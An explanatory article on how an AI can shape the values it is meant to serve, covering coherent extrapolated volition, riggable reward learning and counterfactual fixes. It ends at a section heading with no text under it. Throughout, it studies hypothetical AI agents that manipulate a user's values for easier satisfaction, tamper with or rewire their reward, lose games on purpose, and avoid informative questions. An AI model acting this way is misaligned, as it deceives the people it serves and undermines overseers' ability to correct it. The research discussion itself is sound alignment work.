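# When an AI shapes the values it is supposed to serve: decision-dependence in extrapolated volition

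## Why the values an AI should serve can depend on what the AI does

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. Some researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, have proposed that a very powerful AI should work out people's extrapolated volition and act on it. But such an AI would change the world people live in, and people who live in a different world may come to want different things. The standard for judging the AI's choices therefore depends partly on those choices, a property called decision-dependence.

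### Why idealised wants and not stated ones

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explained extrapolated volition with the example of a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B, and the person he asks knows this. Giving him box A would follow his request exactly but leave him without the diamond. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A, and his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

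Fred's volition is easy to extrapolate when he only lacks facts. In a later version of the example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he doesn't consider a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because extrapolation should also follow Fred's wish to be a better person.

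Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this from Fred to humankind. It is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The AI acts on those wishes only where they converge and reinforce each other, and it also takes into account people's own views about how to extrapolate them. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, specifies that the wishes are those of currently existing humans, supposing they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. Nearly all of them might then agree that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would not intervene in the choice of toppings.

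The reason to idealise people's wishes is that stated wishes are a poor guide. *Positive Alignment* (2026) attributes to Yudkowsky the view that people's current wishes may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent or self-destructive. For example, someone who asks for orange juice does not want the poisoned juice in the refrigerator. Over the longer term, following stated wishes could also lock in people's mistakes. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and a machine that held to the instruction would have bound every later generation to it. An idealised target leaves room for people to outgrow their mistakes. It also leaves room for the AI to influence them, because people can grow in different ways under different conditions.

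*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, objects that an agent following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. The paper proposes minimum requirements for accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish can override. These requirements would rule out shaping people's values by lying to them, but would leave open the choice among honest policies, which can also change people a great deal.

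### An assistant and the user it helps to form

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request of hers for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It can keep encouraging her, which she finds tiresome, or soothe her worries until she eats badly without guilt. It soothes her because that yields more satisfaction. Alice ends up content and approves of what the assistant did, although the outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

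The values an AI should serve depend on who belongs to the constituency, the people whose values count, and on what those people want. An AI can affect who belongs by affecting which people are born, but from here on membership is taken as settled. What the members want can also depend on the AI's decision. In Alice's case, the constituency has the same single member throughout, yet the standard still changes with the AI's decision. This remaining dependence is called second-order circularity.

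Großmann (2026) gives the newest general statement of the problem in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, using the term "performative target shift" for the way an AI's actions influence the preferences and values against which people later evaluate it. In Großmann's example, if many people deal with AI systems every day, norms may drift towards accepting that these systems act on their own account, so that a system that would once have looked overbearing comes to look acceptable. This can happen without any user being deceived.

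### A small model

Some notation makes the circle easier to see. A policy, written a, is a complete plan of what the AI does in every situation it may meet. Three further pieces connect policies with values:

- w(a) stands for the values people come to hold if the AI carries out policy a.
- E is the idealisation procedure, the rule that turns people's actual values into their extrapolated volition. The actual values it starts from are the reference values. If they are the ones people hold under policy a, the result is E(w(a)).
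- B(v) is the policy that is best by values v. For simplicity, suppose there is always exactly one.

Putting the pieces together gives a map from values to values:

F(v) = E(w(B(v)))

An AI that serves some candidate ideal values v carries out B(v), the policy that is best by v. F(v) is the idealised version of the values people hold afterwards. If F(v) equals v, serving v produces people whose idealised values are v again, and v is called a fixed point. The policy B(v) is then self-endorsing, which means it is best by the idealised values people hold once the AI has carried it out.

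Alice's case has two policies. The scores in the table are made up for illustration, and only the order within each row matters.

| Policy carried out | Idealised values that result | Score of encouraging, by those values | Score of soothing, by those values | Best policy by those values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage | Health before ease | 10 | 2 | Encourage |
| Soothe | Ease before health | 3 | 8 | Soothe |

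If v is "health before ease", the best policy is to encourage Alice. Encouragement leads her to put health first on reflection, so F returns the v it started with. If v is "ease before health", the best policy is to soothe her, which leads her to put ease first on reflection, so F again returns the v it started with. Each policy is therefore right only by the values it produces. The fact that 10 is larger than 8 doesn't show which policy is better, because the two numbers belong to different sets of values and nothing so far gives them a common scale.

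Philosophers have described this pattern in human choices that don't involve AI. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. The philosopher will prefer whichever life they lead, and Bykvist sets out the choice in the same kind of grid. In a second example, a person will wish to be single if married and married if single. With those values, F never settles because each answer leads to the opposite one, so neither policy is self-endorsing. Yudkowsky gave a similar example, in which a person doesn't want a banana if given one and complains if not. He called this "muddle", his word for self-contradiction in what a person wants.

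Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by all the sets of values a person could come to hold. In their example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he were to become a believer, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. Most readers will side with the original Bob. But the same mathematical structure could also describe a teacher bringing a student to love a difficult subject, where the influence looks desirable. So the structure alone may not identify the right standard, and choosing between the original and the later values takes some further judgement about which values to start from or how the person's values changed.

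Großmann concludes from the moving target, together with the diversity and conflict of human values, that alignment is not well defined. Decision-dependence alone does not support a conclusion that strong. In the model, w(a) and E(w(a)) can be definite for every policy, but each policy has its own target, and there is so far no rule for choosing among these targets.

### What the AI can change

An AI can influence people without changing the values it should serve. It may change only what people say, it may change the values they hold, or it may change what they would endorse on reflection, and these call for different remedies.

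The values people report can change without any change in the values they hold. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often mentioned quality and personalisation when they reflected on their choices, but neither factor predicted which emails they preferred AI help with. People who were comfortable with AI showed a smaller gap between explanation and preference. The study's interpretation is that comfort removed the need to give a respectable-sounding reason but did not change their preferences. A chatbot that flatters the people who rate its answers may likewise get better ratings without changing what they care about. If only the reports change, w(a) stays the same, and the problem can be fixed by better measurement.

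Asking people about a preference can help to create it, though. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence for this from psychology and economics. People favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate and turn against it when told the equivalent death rate. Their answers also vary with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. An AI that learns values by asking questions is therefore already carrying out part of a policy, and its questions belong in *a*.

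A change in people's actual values may leave their idealised values unchanged. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, long-lasting commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. Hunger or stress changes short-term wants within minutes. If Alice craves fast food on a bad evening, a decent idealisation procedure will discount the craving, and E(w(a)) will stay the same. The deeper layers change more slowly. The surveys in the same review link differences in values between generations to economic security and the stability of institutions. If that link is causal, an AI that ran much of an economy for thirty years could change people's most basic values without trying to persuade anyone.

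The circle would disappear if idealisation always removed such differences. E would then return the same result whatever values went in, both rows of the table would show the same ideal values, and F would be constant. Bykvist doubts that this happens. Full information does not guarantee it, because what a fully informed person wants still depends on that person's character. In a more promising version, each possible self also learns how its own attitudes would change. This works for a bachelor who wants to marry only if he would still favour marriage once married. When he learns that he would not, he drops the wish. It fails for personal ideals, which are not conditional on the person continuing to hold them. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. Alice's first request had this form, since she told the assistant to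 refuse her later self. The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that ideal values converge, though it does not prove that they must diverge.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about people whose moral judgements shift over time, distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might do better to ignore. A change that comes from thinking harder about a case is legitimate. The paper argues that telling the two kinds apart requires knowing the mechanism behind the change, and a record of a person's answers before and after doesn't show that mechanism.

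### The order-of-evaluation problem

Yudkowsky saw the difficulty in 2004. CEV involves looking ahead to check whether anything in the present threatens things that people will later value. But the output of CEV would itself be one of the major forces shaping that future. What the AI should do therefore depends on what future people will value, which depends in turn on what the AI does. In the notation above, v appears on both sides of v = F(v). Yudkowsky wrote that he was still pondering "the order-of-evaluation problem", or what to compute first, to keep the procedure from becoming "an infinite recursion".

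Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky gives a partial rule: the order of evaluation cannot be recursive, but it can iterate into a steady state. A person's present idea of wisdom picks out a somewhat wiser self, whose idea of wisdom picks out the next. Extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self". This rule orders the steps inside E, but it leaves open whether the current self is the Alice who made the request or the Alice who has had a year of soothing.

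Arbital returns to the point when it explains why a superintelligence cannot simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that. The AI itself affects what civilisation will think. Opinion in a world without AI influence is no safe guide either, because people might by then have ruined their own minds while trying to modify their brains. Arbital instead calls for an abstract account of which directions of change are valid, such as changes of moral belief that come from learning new facts.

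There are three main answers to this circularity. The first takes the reference values from a source the AI cannot affect, either a snapshot of people as they are at a stated date or a no-AI counterfactual, meaning the values they would have come to hold had the AI not acted. The second accepts that the AI will shape people and asks it to carry out a self-endorsing policy, one that people would endorse with the values it leads them to hold. The third sets standards for how values may change. Kanwal and Tran, for example, ask that people endorse the changes on reflection, and that the changes rest on good evidence and stay within limits that guard against manipulation.

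## How an AI can steer the values it is learning to serve

If an AI learns what people want while acting on it, and measures its success by whichever answer it ends up with, it does better with an answer that is easy to satisfy than with a hard one. If it learns in a separate stage before acting, it gains nothing during that stage from one answer over another. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an AI a motive to manipulate the selection of its values.

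The table for Alice and her health assistant illustrates this motive. If the assistant scores each policy by the values Alice would end up with under that policy, encouraging her earns 10 and soothing her earns 8, so it encourages her. Doubling both scores in the "Soothe" row changes only their scale, and the values in that row still rank the two policies the same way. But soothing now earns 16, so the assistant switches to it.

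In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out which kinds of learning let an AI steer the values it is learning. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that scores each complete course of events. The AI starts with several candidate reward functions and doesn't know which is correct. A learning process assigns a probability to each candidate for every complete history of the AI's actions and observations.

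### A child asks a parent

In the paper's main example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent for advice. The child's only choice is which parent to ask. Either parent will give a definite answer, and the child adopts it for good. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the Banker target gives a reward of 10 and the Doctor target a reward of 1.

There are four possible worlds, one for each pair of answers. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing by asking, and in effect chooses its own target when it decides which parent to ask.

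To define the problem in general, let a be the AI's policy, h a complete history and R a target. The expected target under a policy is

T(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The inner sum mixes the targets according to how probable each one is after history h. The outer sum averages those mixtures over the histories that the policy may lead to. Three definitions follow:

- Learning is riggable if T(a) ≠ T(a′) for some pair of policies, so that the AI can push the expected target in a direction it prefers.
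- Learning is unriggable if T(a) = T(a′) for every pair of policies. The equality has to hold from every point in the process, given what has happened so far, and not only from the start.
- Learning is uninfluenceable if P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where μ ranges over the possible worlds.

In the last formula, the world the AI is in determines how probable each target is. The history matters only as evidence about which world that is, and the AI's actions have no effect on P(R | μ).

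The child's rule, "adopt the answer you get", can fall under any of the three definitions, depending on the probabilities the child gives to the four worlds before asking (the prior).

| Prior over the parents' answers | Expected target if the child asks the mother | Expected target if the child asks the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker and father says doctor, for certain | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
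| All four pairs of answers, ¼ each | ½ Banker + ½ Doctor | ½ Banker + ½ Doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both say banker, ½; both say doctor, ½ | ½ Banker + ½ Doctor | ½ Banker + ½ Doctor | Uninfluenceable |

With the third prior, the parents agree, and asking either of them reveals a fact that already existed. The second prior produces the same expected targets, but without such a fact. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of the Banker target while this world still has a probability of one half, so the formula requires this world to make Banker certain. If the father says "doctor", this world must make Doctor certain for the same reason. It can't make both targets certain, so the process is influenceable.

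### Why a process that no one can push may still go wrong

Unriggable learning can still fail completely, even though the AI cannot make any target more likely on average. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white (heads) or black (tails), and normally the agent gets a reward for winning with the side it plays. Before the toss, however, the agent can swap the two rewards while leaving the sides alone. Its target is then "white wins" if the coin lands tails instead of heads. The chance of that target is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that has swapped gets its reward when its opponent wins, and it swaps because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

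An unriggable learning process keeps the average target constant, but the agent can still arrange which target goes with which circumstances. Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). Uninfluenceable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, and unriggable learning is like one whose effects average out to zero.

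The same thing could happen to a person's values. Suppose Alice's employer will send her to a city or the countryside with equal probability, and she is equally likely to end up wanting either. Before anyone knows where she is going, her assistant can train her to want whatever she gets. She is still as likely to want the city as the countryside, so the expected target hasn't changed, but satisfying her has become very easy.

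Unriggable learning is also fragile when it is influenceable. The post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that the child's process stays unriggable only while the two worlds in which the parents disagree are equally probable. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now expects her to say "banker" with probability 0.9, while the probability for the father remains 0.5. Asking the mother then has an expected reward of 9.1 and asking the father 5.5, so the child has a reason to prefer the mother's advice. When both answers have a common cause, such as an earlier agreement between the parents on a career, the diary changes the child's expectations about both equally. An AI that learns a great deal about people is unlikely to stay evenly uncertain about how its actions will affect them.

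### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because of a basic rule of probability, often called conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, the average of the beliefs someone might hold after looking, weighted by how likely they think each is, equals what they believe now. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, illustrates the rule with a tossed coin that nobody has yet seen. Suppose heads stands for one target and tails for another. An AI that looks becomes certain of one target, with equal chances of either, while an AI that doesn't look stays at fifty-fifty, so the average is the same in both cases. If the AI instead sets the coin to heads itself, the average changes, and the AI is no longer learning. In an uninfluenceable process, the AI's policy can change how much it finds out about the world but not the average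 of its later beliefs, so the expected target doesn't depend on the policy.

The converse holds in expectation, provided the set of possible worlds is rich enough. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected target after every complete history. The new set of worlds yields the same observations with the same probabilities. An AI's expected reward depends only on these expected targets, so its best policy is the same under both processes. The only obstacle to the construction is a difference in expected target between two policies. An unriggable process has no such difference, so one can assign each world a target that makes the averages match the expected targets. There are usually many more possible worlds than histories, so there are many ways to do this.

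Even the stronger condition, uninfluenceability, does not guarantee sensible behaviour, because the targets assigned to the worlds can be strange. For the child with four equally likely worlds, one solution gives the world where both parents say "banker" the target 1½ Banker − ½ Doctor, and gives each world where they disagree an equal mixture of the two careers. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the world where the father agrees or in one where he disagrees, and the two targets average to exactly Banker. Yet no parent ever recommended counting success as a doctor as a loss. The theorem also covers the chess game, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which the agent still swaps its rewards and loses on purpose.

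The third result is that a policy can sacrifice reward with certainty, meaning that another policy is sure to do better by every candidate target. The child who knows both answers does this if we change the example so that asking the mother subtracts 1 point by either target. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the Banker target, and 1 instead of 0 by the Doctor target.

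A comment on the post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example closer to human values. An AI can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving it is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and it concludes that giving it is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better under both conclusions, but the AI scores each action by the conclusion it would reach after taking that action, so it compares 5 with 1 and gives the heroin.

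An AI that maximises expected reward under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. Its expected target is the same mixture of reward functions whatever it does, and a policy that is certain to score higher on every reward function in the mixture also scores higher on the mixture itself. Under a riggable process the mixture changes with the policy, so this argument fails. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its targets would lead the AI to sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but replaces the reward functions its answers refer to, in a way that preserves mixtures.

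Their proof builds such a relabelling. In the simplest case, the AI has two actions that lead it to different targets, and the new rewards are as follows.

| Action | Target the AI then adopts | Reward by the first target | Reward by the second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | First | 1 | −1 |
| Leave alone | Second | 2 | 0 |

Pushing scores 1 by the target it brings about, while leaving alone scores 0 by the target that results from leaving alone. The AI therefore pushes, even though leaving alone scores one point higher than pushing by either target. A riggable process doesn't always lead to this kind of loss with its actual rewards, but nothing in the learning rule prevents it. Whether it happens depends on how the rewards are scaled, as it did for Alice.

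### Four small experiments

The paper includes experiments in a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one step per turn. From the starting square, the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Reaching the money earns 10 points under the Banker target, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 point under the Doctor target, and each turn subtracts 0.1 points under both. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, its target stays an equal mixture of Banker and Doctor. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action by trial and error.

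They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose target is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. They calculated each agent's true score by treating the mother's answer as correct. The nominal score is the one the standard agent gives itself.

| Prior | What the standard agent does | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
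| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks no one and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but cannot adopt the Banker target until she says it. It therefore spends five turns on a pointless question, while the counterfactual agent goes straight north in one. This is a sacrifice with certainty, because going straight to the money scores higher than the detour under both targets.

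The second case is more troubling. The standard agent avoids asking because it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. Without an answer, its target is still half Banker, so it takes the money and gives itself a score of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the Doctor target, its score is −0.1.

In the third case the process is unriggable, and the standard agent picks the father only because he is closer. It expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. But in half the worlds the mother disagrees with him, so the agent pursues the wrong career and its true score is −0.3. The average over the four outcomes (9.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3) is 2.45.

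In the experiments, a simple learning algorithm found the policies the theory predicts. The true scores depend on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority, so the scores can't show that her advice is better than the father's. If the default walk had led west, the same method would have made the father's answer correct.

### Three envelopes

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with three instructions to a new AI.

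Suppose an AI is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If it properly obeys, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing the AI does now can change what is in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the AI can write the contents itself. A third instruction is to maximise what would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what people would otherwise have written, so the process is again uninfluenceable.

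To turn any learning process into one of the third kind, a designer chooses a fixed default policy and asks what the AI would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | default, μ) P(R | h)

The right-hand side depends on the world and the default policy, not on the policy the AI actually follows. The AI may still look for evidence about the answer, but it gains nothing by changing what it later hears.

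Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar repair with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An AI can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from its actions to its reward. When people train a reward function by giving feedback, the reward function lies on such a path, so an AI may have a reason to tamper with the feedback. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to take the target off the path. One is the counterfactual method. The other, direct learning, treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it. (They use "uninfluenceable" for the condition on expected results that Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.)

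Both methods have drawbacks. With direct learning, a designer has to specify how feedback relates to what the user really intends, and no data can confirm the specification because nobody observes the intention directly. If the specification is wrong, the AI may treat good feedback as uninformative. A counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it under the default policy. Either learner may also seek more information than people would like to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention an AI that forcibly interrogates its user.

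In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed another method for cases where the AI can influence every channel of feedback. Their agent asks people whether they approve of one action while it carries out another, chosen independently. If the action it carries out tampers with the feedback, the tampering does not systematically favour the action being judged. They showed that this keeps the agent's incentives aligned for a natural class of tampering.

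Armstrong and colleagues admit that a process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, which seriously limits their approach. An AI that can influence those people can influence the changes they make. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with people's usual wish to correct a system after seeing how it behaves. *Reward function learning*, an earlier post on the same theory, suggests that people might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, and calls for research on how to measure and limit it.

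Everitt and colleagues offer a partial solution to the conflict. An AI can plan as if its current learning process will stay in place, even if people may later change it. It then has no reason to resist or encourage those changes, and people keep the power to correct it. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the learning process affects the world only through the AI's actions.

### From careers to extrapolated volition

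In the notation from Alice's case, the target is E(w(a)), the idealised version of the values people hold after the AI carries out policy a. If the AI can predict these values and they differ between policies, it can choose its target by choosing a policy, like the child who knows both answers. Removing that choice requires taking the reference values from a source the AI cannot affect. A snapshot corresponds to the first envelope and a no-AI counterfactual to the third.

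Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that a well-designed AI should not have this problem. In an assistance game, a formal model in which an AI helps a person whose reward function it doesn't know, the true reward function is fixed from the start. The best policy treats the person's behaviour as evidence about that function, so it can't rig what it learns. The post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* agrees for cases where the AI can't influence what it is learning about, but points out that many learning processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI might start out thinking it equally likely that it should give people cake or death, and update on what its programmer says. This looks like ordinary learning, but the AI can rig it by manipulating the programmer.

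A fixed reward function may also fail to describe people whose preferences change, according to the post. Someone may refuse heroin but ask for more after a first dose. An AI that assumes the person's reward function is constant has to explain both the refusal and the request, and might conclude that heroin is good for people who are given it without being asked first. Shah replied that the point about rigging still stood, but agreed that people learning new preferences was a challenge that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing".

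Recent formal work has not closed this gap. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to differ from one round of the game to the next, but it fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so its results do not cover an assistant that changes its user's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent may prefer to rewire its own reward when doing so guarantees more reward than any legitimate action could. This strengthens the case that tampering can be the best policy, but the proof concerns the reward signal and does not cover people whose values develop.

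Removing the AI's control over a target also doesn't make the target good. *Reward function learning* lists several uninfluenceable processes that nobody would want. An AI could find out what an adult wants and do the opposite, follow the random answers of an infant, or hold to one arbitrary target and learn nothing. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* adds the example of an AI whose fixed target is that its teacher smiles. It could drug the teacher to produce the smile without changing its target.

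Human values may not be a finished fact that an AI can read, because asking people what they want helps create their preferences. In the discussion below *Reward function learning*, the post's author considers this effect essential, since human preferences are otherwise too contradictory and incomplete to serve as a target, but it also lets an AI manipulate people. An uninfluenceable process prevents this by taking its answer from a source the AI can't influence. Under the theorems, yesterday's envelope and the envelope from a world without the AI are equally good, so choosing between them, and justifying the use of either, requires moral argument.

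## The case for starting from values the AI cannot touch

Taking the reference values from a source the AI cannot influence removes the circle. Suppose w₀ is the set of values people hold on the date of a snapshot. The AI's target is then E(w₀) whatever policy it carries out, so the map F returns the same result for every v and has exactly one fixed point. The same is true of a no-AI counterfactual, where w₀ is the set of values people would have developed without the AI. In Alice's case, a snapshot from the day she made her request gives "health before ease", and by those values encouraging her scores 10 and soothing her scores 2. The thanks she would later give for being soothed don't count.

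### Rightness as a constant

This may be convenient engineering, but that doesn't explain why the values of one date should have authority over later ones. Yudkowsky's answer comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised his position as "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* treats this summary as a misunderstanding and explains the position again, starting with an AI built on the principle "Do what I want". Such an AI can satisfy the principle by making its programmer want something easier to supply.

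To rule this out, Yudkowsky takes the word "right" to name a fixed standard, which Arbital describes as a "logical constant". When a person uses the word, the standard is the extrapolated volition of that person's brain at that time. The brain determines which standard the person is talking about, but altering the brain does not alter the standard. Similarly, if a unit of length is defined as the king's foot on coronation day, the unit stays the same if the foot later swells.

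*By Which It May Be Judged*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, compares morality to arithmetic. If two apples and three apples lie on a table, the product of the two numbers is 6, but nobody would find a 6 by grinding up the table. Likewise, no rearrangement of matter would make it right to kill babies, so rightness can't be a physical thing. Suppose an AI gave everyone a drug that made them approve of murder. They would call murder right, but it would still be wrong by the standard that undrugged people refer to, so an AI that serves this standard would gain nothing by handing out the drug.

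A constant standard can still lead to different verdicts in different circumstances. Whether to fetch someone orange juice depends on whether the juice is poisoned, and it can also depend on what people come to want. If Alice believes today that her grandchildren should choose their own religion, E(w₀) gives weight to their later wishes, and an AI that serves E(w₀) should too. Under the snapshot, present people have the authority to decide which later wishes count, and they can leave a great deal open.

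Philosophers had already considered a similar device. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which meant imagining it as fully as possible. This seems to imply that other things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different. One way to avoid this is to "rigidify" the account by tying value to the dispositions we actually have. Lewis thought this made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. If we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, we could have tied the word "value" to our actual dispositions in the same way, and we would have spoken truly when we called those things valuable.

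The doubt applies to AI almost unchanged, because Arbital's constant belongs to a person at a particular time. After a year of soothing, Alice can tie "right" to her brain as it is then, and the soothing was right by that constant. The earlier and later Alice each have a stable standard, but neither standard gives the other Alice a reason to change her mind.

Defenders of the snapshot can reply that deciding whether to switch on an AI doesn't require a neutral standpoint, because the people deciding have to use the values they have. If they would think a policy disastrous after full reflection, they shouldn't think better of it just because it would produce its own supporters. This seems a good argument for refusing to count approval that the AI itself would create. It is a weaker argument for taking the snapshot this year rather than last year or next year.

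### Christiano's formal definition

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turned this kind of starting point into a mathematical definition. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. Christiano did not think the definition adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He called it the first precise goal he knew of that is "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

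The definition has four steps:

1. Researchers record a person's behaviour, including data from brain scans. H is the simplest model of the person that is consistent with the recorded inputs and outputs.
2. H gets access to T, a hypothetical computer with unlimited power.
3. H deliberates for as long as it takes to work out what should be done.
4. The whole process returns a single number, U, between 0 and 1. The real AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

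In the first step, the model has to single out one person from a limited record. *What is paul-boxing?*, a later discussion in which Christiano explains the scheme, argues that this is easier than it sounds, because a slightly wrong model of a mind soon makes bad predictions and observations of the person rule it out.

Christiano's summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it describe how the third step might go. H would probably begin by creating very pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, which could include copies of H, simulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. They could also study the kinds of minds that humans might one day turn themselves into. But because the definition starts from one person, other people's values are included only if H brings them in.

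The fourth step looks odd because the AI tries to raise U, which takes no input from the real world. But U can still depend on how the AI behaves, because the deliberators can use T to simulate the real AI and return a high number if it behaves as they think it should. They might, for example, reward it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent. The real AI only needs to reason about what number this process would return, without running it, just as a person can be confident that U would be low if the AI tortured people.

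In the notation used for Alice, H supplies w₀ and the deliberation is E. The AI can't cause a change in either, because the records that pick out H already exist and the deliberation is mathematical, as fixed as the digits of pi. One participant in the discussion called this the reverse of the usual problem of keeping an AI in a box, since here the program must not let the AI in. The barrier blocks only causal influence, but the deliberators think about the AI and may respond to what they expect of it.

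Several objections in the discussion concern what the deliberation would do to H. One reader compared it to kidnapping someone and making them spend the rest of their life on an obvious moral question. After ten years, the captive might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano pointed out that H could make a pleasant world, but he also worried that anyone with an apparently infinitely powerful computer would soon realise they were in a hypothetical, which could change their views about how much people in hypotheticals matter. Another reader noted that if human values are largely selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the living people they were meant to represent.

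A further objection is that the AI might not understand its own goal. Suppose the designers replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but is practically impossible to reverse. The definition would still pick out the same H by searching for data that match the code, and people would still know that torture scores badly, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition. An AI with modest computing power might find raw brain data almost as hard to interpret. One reply was that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The objector doubted that it would know what to ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally. Until the AI understands U well enough, its goal gives it no guidance about protecting people, and it might also use up enormous resources trying to calculate U.

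A later proposal called QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", takes the same approach. A person receives a question and writes an answer during a recorded period, and the AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different. *The formal goal is a pointer* answers the objection that nobody could compute the result of such plans. It argues that designers need only point to human values, because a self-improving AI will build a very good model of those values anyway. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* accepts that the plan gives power to the person it points to, so that if this person had wanted above all to fill the world with diamonds, the AI would do so.

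### The later version and its chain of delegates

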